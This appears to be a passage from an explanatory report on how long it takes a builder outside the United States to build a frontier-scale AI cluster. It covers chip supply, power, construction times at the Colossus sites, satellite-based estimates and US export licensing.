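# Lead times for building a new frontier-scale AI cluster outside the United States

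## What a frontier-scale cluster is and how its lead time is counted

Companies train the strongest AI models on clusters, which are very large groups of specialised chips at one site, connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single computation. A frontier-scale cluster has computing capacity comparable to that of the largest clusters operating at the time. The five largest known sites are all in the United States. A government or company building such a cluster elsewhere needs the chips, a building for them, and as much electricity as a city uses. The cluster's lead time is the time from the decision to build it to the first large training run.

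Most public figures on such sites come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. At the end of November 2026, it ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first in the world, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Both units are explained below. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the site.

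| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

The ranking of the largest AI data centers changes quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

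It is a matter of judgement how close to the largest cluster a site must be to count as comparable. One million H100e is a reasonable threshold for December 2026, and only Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene exceed it. The threshold will rise, since the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The leader in March 2025 was the first Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and 300 MW according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). A campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is now well past that, at 473 MW and 584,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), but it has only about 40% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

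All these totals are for whole sites, and the cluster available for one training run can be smaller. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are within roughly 10 km of each other and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A company may also split a site between many jobs.

### The units

An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit performance of one H100, an Nvidia chip. "8-bit" refers to the short number format that most frontier training runs use. The H100's data sheet gives 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and that training runs seldom take. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore halves it, to 1.979 × 10^15, and converts any site like this:

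H100e = (number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

In March 2026, for example, two buildings were running at Stargate Abilene, which OpenAI uses. Epoch AI put their combined peak at 5.04 × 10^20 operations per second. At 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second per H100, that equals about 254,700 H100e. The buildings had 206 MW of IT power, meaning power available to servers, networking and storage. Cooling, lighting and other overhead brought facility power to 288 MW, 1.4 times as much.

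Builders have to base their requests to grid operators or turbine makers on facility power. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for everyone else. At 1.4, a newcomer would need about 1,740 MW to match Colossus 2. Average consumption is usually 60–80% of capacity, but the supply has to cover the peak.

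Neither unit fully measures what a cluster can do. H100e measures theoretical speed, which Pilz and colleagues caution does not necessarily match usefulness in large-scale training. The amount of computing a megawatt supports also depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW but only 81,000 H100e, because its Ascend chips do less work per watt. That is about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. A builder using chips like those at Horinger would need about 3.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power to equal Colossus 2, so the choice of chip can lengthen the wait for electricity.

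### Where a cluster stands and who controls it

A non-US builder is a state or company outside the United States that builds a cluster for its own use, whoever makes the chips. A French company that builds a cluster with Nvidia chips qualifies, as does Huawei when it uses its own, but an American company that builds in Norway does not.

Many foreign sites do not meet this definition or cannot be classified. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), the chips at that Abu Dhabi project will probably belong to G42, an Emirati AI company, while the user will be OpenAI. The project is good evidence of how fast a builder can put up halls and find power in the Gulf, but much weaker evidence of how soon the Emirates could run a cluster of that size for their own models. American sites can also have foreign users, and in June 2026 Epoch AI listed G42 among the users of one, Lake Mariner.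 The owner and the user can differ even within one country. SpaceXAI owns the chips in the first Colossus, but Epoch AI has listed Anthropic as its user since an agreement in May 2026.

Often nobody outside knows. Nusajaya's chip owner is unknown, and Epoch AI's database names a user, sometimes speculatively, for 71 of 96 sites.

### From the decision to the first training run

Most published figures for construction speed are build times, which run from land clearing, or the start of conversion work in an existing building, to first operation or some stated capacity. One example is the 122 days that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* cites for the first Colossus.

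The measured lead time depends a good deal on the end point. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates land clearing at Colossus 2 to 28 February 2025 and first operation to 19 October, less than eight months later. The site then had 239 MW of IT power. It reached 946 MW in the middle of June 2026, more than fifteen months after clearing began.

The starting point matters more for a builder that has yet to begin. Epoch AI counts build time from when land clearing or construction becomes visible in satellite images, or when local permits show it. By then the builder may have spent months or years getting permission, ordering transformers and waiting for a grid operator to promise capacity, all of which counts toward lead time but not build time.

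A simple formula puts the parts together, with each wait in months from the decision to build:

lead time = max(chips, power, building) + commissioning

power = min(grid connection, on-site generation)

The first line takes a maximum because the cluster needs chips, power and a building, and a builder can pursue them at the same time, so the site is ready when the slowest of the three is. "Building" covers land, permits, construction and fit-out, which is the installation of power, cooling, racks and cabling in a finished shell. Commissioning comes afterwards because engineers can test the whole system only once every part is in place. The second line takes a minimum because the builder can use either the public grid or its own power plant beside the data center, and will start with whichever is ready first.

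In a hypothetical project, chips take 9 months, the building 18, a grid connection 48, on-site generation 30 and commissioning 3. Power arrives after min(48, 30) = 30 months. The site is ready for commissioning after max(9, 30, 18) = 30 months, so the first training run can start after 33.

If the builder hired a faster construction crew and finished the building in 4 months instead of 18, the maximum would still be 30 months and the lead time would still be 33. The building would stand empty for longer, because on-site generation is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that fixes the finishing date, and the building is not. Faster chip deliveries would not shorten the lead time either. If the power plant took 20 months, though, the lead time would fall to 23 months. If it took 12, the building would become the slowest part, the lead time would be 21 months, and a faster construction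 crew would be worth paying for. Without on-site generation, the same builder would wait 51 months.

The case also shows how build time can understate a project's lead time. A builder that expects power in month 30 has no reason to hurry and might not clear the land until month 12. Satellite images would then show 21 months from clearing to operation, even though the whole project took 33 months.

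The formula simplifies real projects, because many sites use both sources of power. The plan for Stargate Abilene, for example, was to start on its own gas generation and connect to the grid as the site grew. If on-site generation can supply only a quarter of the load, the minimum applies only to that quarter, and the rest has to wait for the grid. Lead time therefore has to be calculated for a stated capacity, since the first 200 MW of a site will have a shorter lead time than the full gigawatt.

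Uncertainty also adds time. If the power and the building are each equally likely to take 24 or 36 months, independently, each takes 30 months on average. But the later of the two takes 36 months in three cases out of four, so the average wait for both is 33 months. A schedule based only on average durations therefore tends to be too short. Having two possible sources of power shortens the expected wait, because one may come early when the other is late.

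### How outsiders date and measure a site

Analysts recognise an AI data center from above by the cooling units around it or on its roof, the rows of diesel backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are coarse, but they are frequent and detailed enough to show when the ground was cleared and when a roof went on. Epoch AI also buys commercial images with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel or finer, which is enough to count the fans on a cooling unit.

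The date when servers start running is harder to determine. By default, Epoch AI assumes that they start 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Images sometimes provide better evidence, and at Horinger the analysts checked them for coloured smears from spinning fans and for water vapour above the cooling towers. Company announcements are less consistent, because some firms call a site operational when it draws power and others when the computing cluster comes online.

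Cooling equipment also gives an estimate of size, because nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type and dimensions, multiplies by the number of units, and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power. In one test of the cooling estimate, for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, the model gave 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit implied about 212 MW.

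If the number and type of chips are known, a cluster's power can be estimated more reliably by multiplying the number of chips by the server power each one needs, then adding 14% for networking and other IT equipment. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. By comparison, a SpaceX stock-market filing listed about 110,000 processors and 210 MW for the site's first cluster. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to be server power alone, and adding 14% gives the 239 MW in Epoch's record.

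Unlike images, an air-quality permit usually states how many generators or gas turbines a company plans to install and how large they are, often before anything stands on the site. But plans change, and publication rules vary widely between countries, which makes future capacity harder to judge in many of the places where a non-US builder would work. Company claims also need checking. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported satellite evidence of 350 MW of cooling at a site that was supposed to have reached a gigawatt.

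Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 would be a range of 890 to 1,740 MW. Company disclosures probably narrow that range, but few sites outside the United States have disclosures as detailed. Compute estimates can be less accurate than power estimates because they depend on which chips a site uses. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the compute estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after a change in the assumed mix of chips, while the power estimate fell by only 2 MW.

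Some "current" figures are partly forecasts. About half of Nusajaya's 473 MW is in buildings that were nearly complete in April 2026, and Epoch AI assumed they would need six more months to finish and reach full capacity. The date of 1 December 2026 for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is based on an image from November 2025.

The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 MW are the easiest to miss. A frontier-scale cluster would be much harder to miss because its cooling plant is so large, but its owner and chips could stay unclear for a long time.

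Selection bias is the more serious problem for lead times, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Suppose ten builders decided to build on the same day. If four never got a grid connection or cleared any land, and the other six took two years each, the database would show six projects averaging two years and leave out the four that failed. Build times from this source are best read as times for projects that had already got past the early obstacles.

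Even those dates can slip. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be fully operational by September 2027. The estimate is now the second quarter of 2028.

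## Construction and fit-out, and how Colossus took 122 days

A large data center on empty land usually takes about two years to build. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its 2026 share sale, uses two years as an industry benchmark for a 100 MW site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and Quartz (2026) gives 18 to 36 months including the search for a site. The first Colossus took 122 days, by its owner's count. The owner saved most of the difference by starting with a finished building and postponing work that other builders do first.

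### From a chosen site to a running cluster

Before clearing any land, a builder needs a design, planning permission and usually environmental permits for generators and water use. How long this takes depends on local law, so no single figure is typical. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. Quartz's upper figure is 36 months, which would leave a year or so for preparation. Builders can order equipment during this time if they are willing to pay before they have permission.

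Satellite images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, show when the next stages took place. On 14 October 2024, they showed the outline of the site and the start of a road. By 3 April 2025, almost six months later, crews had still not finished the foundations. The steel frame was nearly complete in late August, and the roof was well advanced by 13 November. The frame and most of the roof therefore took about seven months.

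Epoch AI allows 150 days for fit-out, from a finished roof to first operation, to complete the interior work, install the racks and connect the network. Adding those 150 days to the Ajman dates gives 18 months from ground-breaking to first operation, near the bottom of the usual range.

Much of the electrical and cooling equipment is outside the halls, so crews can install it while others work on the shell. The substation at the first Colossus took eight to ten months. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, marked it as "future" on a map of the site in July 2024. Its cables were almost connected in March 2025, and by May it was supplying 142 MW. At Colossus 2, crews started building one large array of cooling fans after October 2025 and had it running by 6 April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

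| Stage | Approximate time | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | Up to a year, sometimes more | Equipment orders |
| Clearing, ground works, foundations | 6 months | Substation, rack assembly off site |
| Steel frame, roof, cladding | 7 months | Substation, cooling plant |
| Substation | 8–10 months | All building work |
| Cooling plant | Up to 6 months per array | Frame, roof, fit-out |
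| Fit-out, racks, network | 5 months from finished roof | Cooling plant, work on later halls |
| First rack to first training | 19 days at Colossus | Fit-out of other halls |

Most of these times come from a single site, and the last is a record. The 19 days fall within the five months of fit-out. Commissioning has no separate row because the 150 days end with servers running, so they include tests of the first hall. Testing a whole cluster takes longer, but a builder can do it hall by hall.

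Foundations, frame, roof and fit-out have to be done in order, and together take the 18 months. The substation and cooling plant can be built within that period if the equipment arrives on time. To save a lot of construction time, a builder therefore has to avoid the ground works and the shell, which take 13 of the 18 months.

### How xAI built Colossus

xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, did that by taking over an empty factory in south-west Memphis where Electrolux had made household appliances. The building gave it about 750,000 square feet (70,000 square metres) under one roof.

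A factory lacks a data center's air-handling equipment, but the racks made most of it unnecessary. Kennedy (2024) describes them in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, written after a tour that Supermicro, a server maker, paid for. Each rack held eight servers, each with eight H100 chips, and a pump unit that sent liquid past the chips. Fans pushed the remaining warm air through a radiator in the rack's rear door, which cooled it before it returned to the hall. The builders mainly had to bring in water pipes, power cables and outdoor chillers.

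Supermicro assembled its racks in San Jose, California, and shipped them ready to "plug and play", in the words of its chief executive, Charles Liang (Gerut, 2025, *Super Micro CEO Charles Liang said he teamed up with Elon Musk’s*). Dell supplied about half of the racks. At 64 chips per rack, 100,000 chips fill roughly 1,560 racks, which xAI spread over four halls of 25,000 chips each.

Much of the work left on site was cabling. Every server had nine network links, or about 112,500 across the cluster, and workers cut each fibre run to length and labelled it. Kennedy attributes the speed to a surge of specialists from different suppliers, many more of whom were there during construction than on the day of filming.

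According to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, though the first job probably did not use all the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site at 25,000 H100e on 11 August 2024, equivalent to one hall, and at 100,000 on 2 September.

The existing substation at the factory could supply only 8 MW, but the finished cluster had 139 MW of IT power. xAI filled most of the gap with gas generators. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, dates the arrival of the first mobile generators to June 2024. The site was next to a large gas main, so the generators had fuel as soon as crews connected them.

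The company also installed Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, because the chips' power demand jumped and dropped within milliseconds as they switched between calculating and communicating. Kennedy reports that these swings had strained the installation and that the batteries made it more reliable.

### When the 122 days began and ended

The 122-day figure comes from Elon Musk, who wrote on 2 September 2024 that the team had brought 100,000 chips online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish". Musk did not say what counted as the start. Counting back from that weekend gives a start date between 1 and 3 May, but other records suggest different dates.

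| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 May 2024, implied by Musk's figure | 31 August–2 September, 100,000 chips online | 122 |
| 24 April, first road work visible from space | 11 August, 25,000 H100e running | 109 |
| 24 April | 2 September, 100,000 H100e running | 131 |
| June, reported choice of the site | 2 September | 64–93 |
| 24 April | 17 February 2025, 200,000 chips running | 299 |

The June date comes from *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) and is the basis for that article's headline figure of three months. It is hard to reconcile with road work in April, and may be when the choice became public. Cleanview says the cluster started up four months after the first generators arrived, but its own timeline has the generators arriving in June and the cluster running in September, three months later.

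The satellite date is the best evidence for the start of physical work, and it agrees with Musk's count to within about nine days. The decision to build must have come before 24 April, but none of these dates marks it, so the lead time for 100,000 chips was more than 131 days by an unknown amount.

The length of the expansion is less certain. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* repeats the company's figure of about 92 days to double the cluster to 200,000 chips. If those days ran from 2 September, they ended on 3 December 2024. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 chips to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. On that day, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. The 92 days may cover only installation, or may have started later than September.

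Colossus started in an existing building, so Epoch AI's 150 days for fit-out are a fairer standard for its 122 days than the longer times others have used. Liang told Gerut that such a project would usually take a year or longer, and SpaceX compares it with the two-year benchmark for undeveloped land. Going by the satellite dates, the first servers were running after 109 days, about six weeks sooner than Epoch AI's figure. xAI deserves more credit than those six weeks suggest, because it also had to convert a factory and bring in its own power, and it had the other three halls running three weeks later.

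### The waits that Colossus avoided or put off

The project avoided some of the usual waits because the main building required no land clearing or shell construction. The city also approved the project quickly, and Hetzner reports that locals were alarmed by how hastily officials agreed to it.

Other waits had ended before the 122 days began. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, more than the $5.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates the first 100,000 H100e cost. It also took some chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company, whereas a newcomer would have had to join the queue for them.

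xAI postponed the full grid supply. MLGW and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which generates most of the region's power, approved 150 MW at first and planned another 150 MW for later. In return, xAI agreed to let the utility cut its supply when the grid was under stress. The first 150 MW was available by May 2025. The substation for the rest was still under construction on 19 October 2025, and its cables were in place by 11 February 2026. Full grid power therefore arrived roughly 14 to 17 months after the cluster started.

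The permanent cooling plant also came late. xAI began with air-cooled chillers and in September 2025 was replacing some of them with large cooling towers. During the replacement, Epoch AI's estimate of the site's working capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100 equivalents and did not recover until November. By February 2026 the towers provided all the cooling.

The company also started running gas turbines before it had permission for all of them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but that aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, which the federation considers a clear violation. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after complaints. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, about ten months after the cluster started, and 12 were visible in October.

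xAI went further at Colossus 2, which had no utility power when Cleanview described it in May 2026. The company bought a former power plant site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and installed turbines on trailers there. Mississippi's regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no air permits because they were mobile and each would stay for less than 12 months. By July 2026 there were 69 turbines with a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

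The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued in April 2026. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The judge accepted that the regulator had told the company otherwise, but held that this did not bind the court. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

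That case is still open. Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators for the site in March 2026, but Colossus 2 had started its first cluster the previous October. Waiting for that permit would have delayed the start by at least five months, and none of the permanent generators was in place by mid-May. Not waiting put the whole site at risk. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop the turbines, xAI answered that its data centers could not function without them.

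### American build times since Colossus

Colossus 2 also began with an existing building, a warehouse of about a million square feet built in 2023. Reported build times vary even more than those for the first Colossus. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster online in 91 days. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports that 200 MW was running six months after the company acquired the site. Epoch AI's dates for land clearing and first operation are 233 days apart.

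If the 91 days ended with first operation on 19 October 2025, they began on 20 July, when crews had already been at work for almost five months, so SpaceX's figure probably covers only fit-out. The 233 days are a better guide for planning a project. Colossus 2 added 239 MW of IT power in that time, or about 1 MW a day. The first Colossus achieved much the same rate over 131 days, so the first cluster at Colossus 2 was built no faster. Later phases were faster, and the average from land clearing to the 946 MW of June 2026 was 2 MW a day.

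Colossus 2 took longer to reach a gigawatt than the company had said. Musk announced a gigawatt there in January 2026, months before the site had enough cooling for it, and SpaceX's prospectus later gave a combined total of about 1.0 GW for Colossus and Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's IT power at 490 MW on 6 April 2026 and 946 MW ten weeks later. If facility power is 1.4 times IT power, the site passed 1 GW between those dates, 13 to 15.5 months after land clearing.

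In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years for the American sites it tracked. The one-year figure was a projection for Colossus 2, so the fastest time so far is a little over a year. Epoch AI also forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. Its latest ranking uses IT power, so the figures below are roughly converted to facility power by multiplying by 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and by 1.4 for the other two.

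| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW of facility power | IT power, late November (MW) | Facility power, converted (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 1,037 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | February | 1,246 | 1,740 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, at Fayetteville | March, borderline | 636 | 760 |
| Prometheus | May | 676 | 810 |
| Stargate Abilene | July | 824 | 1,150 |

Three of the five exceed a gigawatt of facility power, the measure the forecast used, but only two exceed a gigawatt of IT power. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta fall short even if facility power is 1.4 times IT power, although Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain enough that Prometheus in particular could be above a gigawatt.

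Sites that did pass 1 GW were mostly late. Colossus 2 passed it two to four months after its expected month. According to Epoch AI, Stargate Abilene went from 618 to 824 MW of IT power on 1 November, so it passed the 1 GW threshold about three months after its expected month of July. New Carlisle had passed it by 19 October, but the exact month is unclear.

These were some of the world's richest and most experienced builders, and all five sites were already under construction when Epoch AI made its forecast. A first-time builder abroad can expect delays at least as long, even after groundwork has begun.

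### What a builder abroad could copy

**Reused buildings** save the most time. Judging by Ajman, a finished shell removes about 13 months of ground works, framing and roofing. The building needs a very large open hall, a floor strong enough for liquid-filled racks, and outdoor space for cooling plant, and its owner must be willing to sell. Buying a warehouse would gain little without gas or high-voltage power nearby. Colossus had a gas main and a substation next to it, and the Southaven plant came with high-voltage lines to a neighbouring power station.

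One building is also unlikely to be enough. The Electrolux factory, after all its expansions, holds 276,000 H100e, about a quarter of what now counts as frontier scale. xAI added a second warehouse of about 810,000 square feet in Southaven and is building a third building for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expects it to finish in February 2027. A builder abroad could start training early on a smaller cluster in an old factory while it constructs new halls for the full capacity.

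Prefabrication moves work from the site to factories, where it can proceed before the building is ready. Colossus relied on it for racks, batteries, chillers and mobile generators. A foreign builder can buy most of the same equipment, subject to export licences for the chips. It has to settle the design early, since a change to the cooling system can make finished racks useless, and pay for equipment months before it can run any of it. Racks full of chips also need careful transport and a supplier's engineers on site. Those engineers were a short flight from Memphis, but it would be harder to bring large numbers of them to another country.

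Where no suitable building exists, **tents** are quicker to put up than a permanent shell. Meta used weatherproof tents in 2025 to house servers sooner than permanent halls would have allowed. Tents still need a level concrete floor, power and cooling, so they save the months of framing and roofing but not the groundworks. Heat, dust and storms would make them a poor choice in some countries. They are also less secure against intruders, which matters to a government that wants to train sensitive models.

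**Round-the-clock labour** can shorten any step limited by working hours, especially cabling and pipework. Three crews on eight-hour shifts, seven days a week, cover 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a single crew on a normal schedule. Extra shifts don't make concrete harden faster or transformers arrive sooner. The builder needs labour laws that allow night and weekend work, neighbours or officials who tolerate the noise, and several times the usual number of electricians and pipefitters, whom a small country may have to recruit abroad.

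All four methods speed up construction, which was worthwhile in Memphis because mobile generators were available immediately. These generators are harder to find now, partly because of SpaceX. According to Cleanview, SpaceX's main rental supplier, Solaris, has committed about 1,140 MW to the company, two-thirds of Solaris's order book. In April 2026 SpaceX also agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. A builder abroad who used the same methods today would have to compete with SpaceX for mobile generators or join the order backlog for new ones.

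## Getting the chips: orders, export licences and Chinese substitutes

In its study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000. At those rates, Nvidia makes enough chips to fill a frontier-scale cluster of one million H100e about every 16 days, while Huawei will not make enough for one all year. The wait for chips therefore depends mostly on whether a builder can buy from Nvidia, how much Nvidia will sell it, and whether US export law allows the sale.

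### From wafer to rack

A factory prints many copies of an AI chip's logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, on a silicon wafer. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's logic dies. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers put several in one package. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. A packaging plant then places logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a base with thousands of fine wires that carry data between them. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. In Nvidia's standard design, 72 of these chips go into one rack, connected by their own fast network.

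Epoch AI assumes that a Huawei chip takes five months to make, counting from the start of its memory wafer. Nvidia's chips go through much the same stages, so five months is a fair minimum for an order that Nvidia has to make from scratch, before rack assembly and shipping.

Memory is the scarcest part in late 2026. Nvidia takes an estimated 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and still does not have enough. It is reportedly considering versions of Rubin Ultra, an upcoming flagship chip, with as little as 192 GB of memory instead of the terabyte first reported. The three main HBM makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants, but construction runs through 2030.

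A new buyer's wait depends on its share of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, or about 490,000 a month. The table uses the example of a newcomer that orders 300,000 chips, or about 1.2 million H100e at this year's average performance. It assumes five months of production before the first delivery and a constant share after that.

| Share of Nvidia's output | Chips per month | Months of deliveries | Months from order to last delivery |
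|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,800 | 31 | 36 |
| 5% | 24,600 | 12 | 17 |
| 10% | 49,200 | 6 | 11 |

Colossus 2 has computing capacity equal to about 6% of Nvidia's 2026 output, and its owner took more than a year to install it. Getting 5% would be a good result for a newcomer, so a year and a half is a reasonable planning estimate for the full order, although training could start on the first chips delivered. The wait for a given amount of computing should shorten as production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028, but a frontier-scale cluster will also be much larger by then.

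Chips that already exist arrive much sooner, as did those that xAI took over from Tesla. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). That was within six weeks of US approval, so Nvidia must have started making them before the approval.

Large buyers try to secure chips years ahead. Humain publicised a plan for 600,000 chips over three years, and G42 sought 100,000 a year in talks with Washington. Neither figure was a firm delivery schedule, and the approvals that followed were far smaller.

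### Who needs a US licence

US export law covers Nvidia's chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which buyers need a licence. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, added five more countries, and removed most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration drew up in January 2025.

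| Buyer | Licence needed for advanced Nvidia chips in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Company in France, Norway or Britain | No, unless its data center serves Chinese firms on a large scale |
| UAE government, G42 and other approved companies in the UAE | No, with the same exception |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes |
| Humain and other Saudi companies | Yes |
| Company in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless its headquarters or parent company is in the US |
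| Company in China | Yes, and only some chips have a realistic chance of approval |
| Chinese company building abroad | Yes, in any country |

The exception for Chinese customers applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 it is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of a frontier-scale cluster. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. A European builder that rents out spare capacity must therefore check who its customers are, but one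 that builds only for its own use should face no licensing delay.

A Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by building abroad, because it needs a licence wherever it is located, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

#### The Gulf

G42 and Humain waited about six months for their first large approvals. President Trump announced AI agreements on a visit to the Gulf in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not authorise the exports until 19 November. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) gives the limit as 35,000 GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and Just Security's account implies that each company could buy that many. At 2 kW each, 35,000 chips need 70 MW of IT power. They provide about 87,500 H100e, less than a tenth of what a frontier-scale cluster needs.

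The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and Just Security reports that Washington first pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. By July 2026, nearly eight months after the approvals, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42.

A builder can wait for a licence and for production at the same time if Nvidia accepts its order before the licence is granted. Six months for approval would then add little to a 17-month wait. Approval for too few chips is a bigger problem, because the builder has to apply again and cannot know how long the next decision will take.

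On 10 July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a group of countries that otherwise consists of NATO members and other close allies. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says that the Emirati government and certain companies can now receive AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42 and its subsidiary Core42 among those companies, along with American companies operating in the country, such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

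The exemption does not cover every Emirati buyer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes company-by-company approval. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was not on the exempt list, though the Commerce Department promised to "favorably review" applications to supply it. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences.

#### South-East Asia and the risk of a sudden change

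BIS (2026) announced its new rule on 15 November, four days before it took effect. *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (The National, 2026) appeared on 26 November. A Malaysian company that ordered chips in October, when it didn't need a licence, could therefore have lost its delivery date within weeks. The rule exempts some shipments already on their way, but only for 30 days and under conditions.

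The UAE's exemption could also end if leadership changes in Washington or relations shift within the region, according to Just Security. A builder that takes delivery in stages over 17 months bears this risk until the last rack arrives.

#### China and the H200

Chinese companies cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but they may be able to buy the H200, which has about the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory bandwidth. Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow its sale to China, and the following month BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications.

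According to the Federal Register, the conditions bar sales to China that divert factory capacity from chips for US customers, and they require the buyer to screen its own users. They also cap each product's total shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States.

That cap makes an H200 cluster at frontier scale unlikely. One million H200s for China would require two million in the United States. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites reports that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and about half as many in 2024, and that about 900,000 of the 2025 chips belonged to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Even if every 2024 chip was a Hopper, Nvidia made only about 3.1 million Hoppers of all models in those two years, for all countries. The cap is therefore probably below one million, and several Chinese companies would have to share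 whatever BIS approved.

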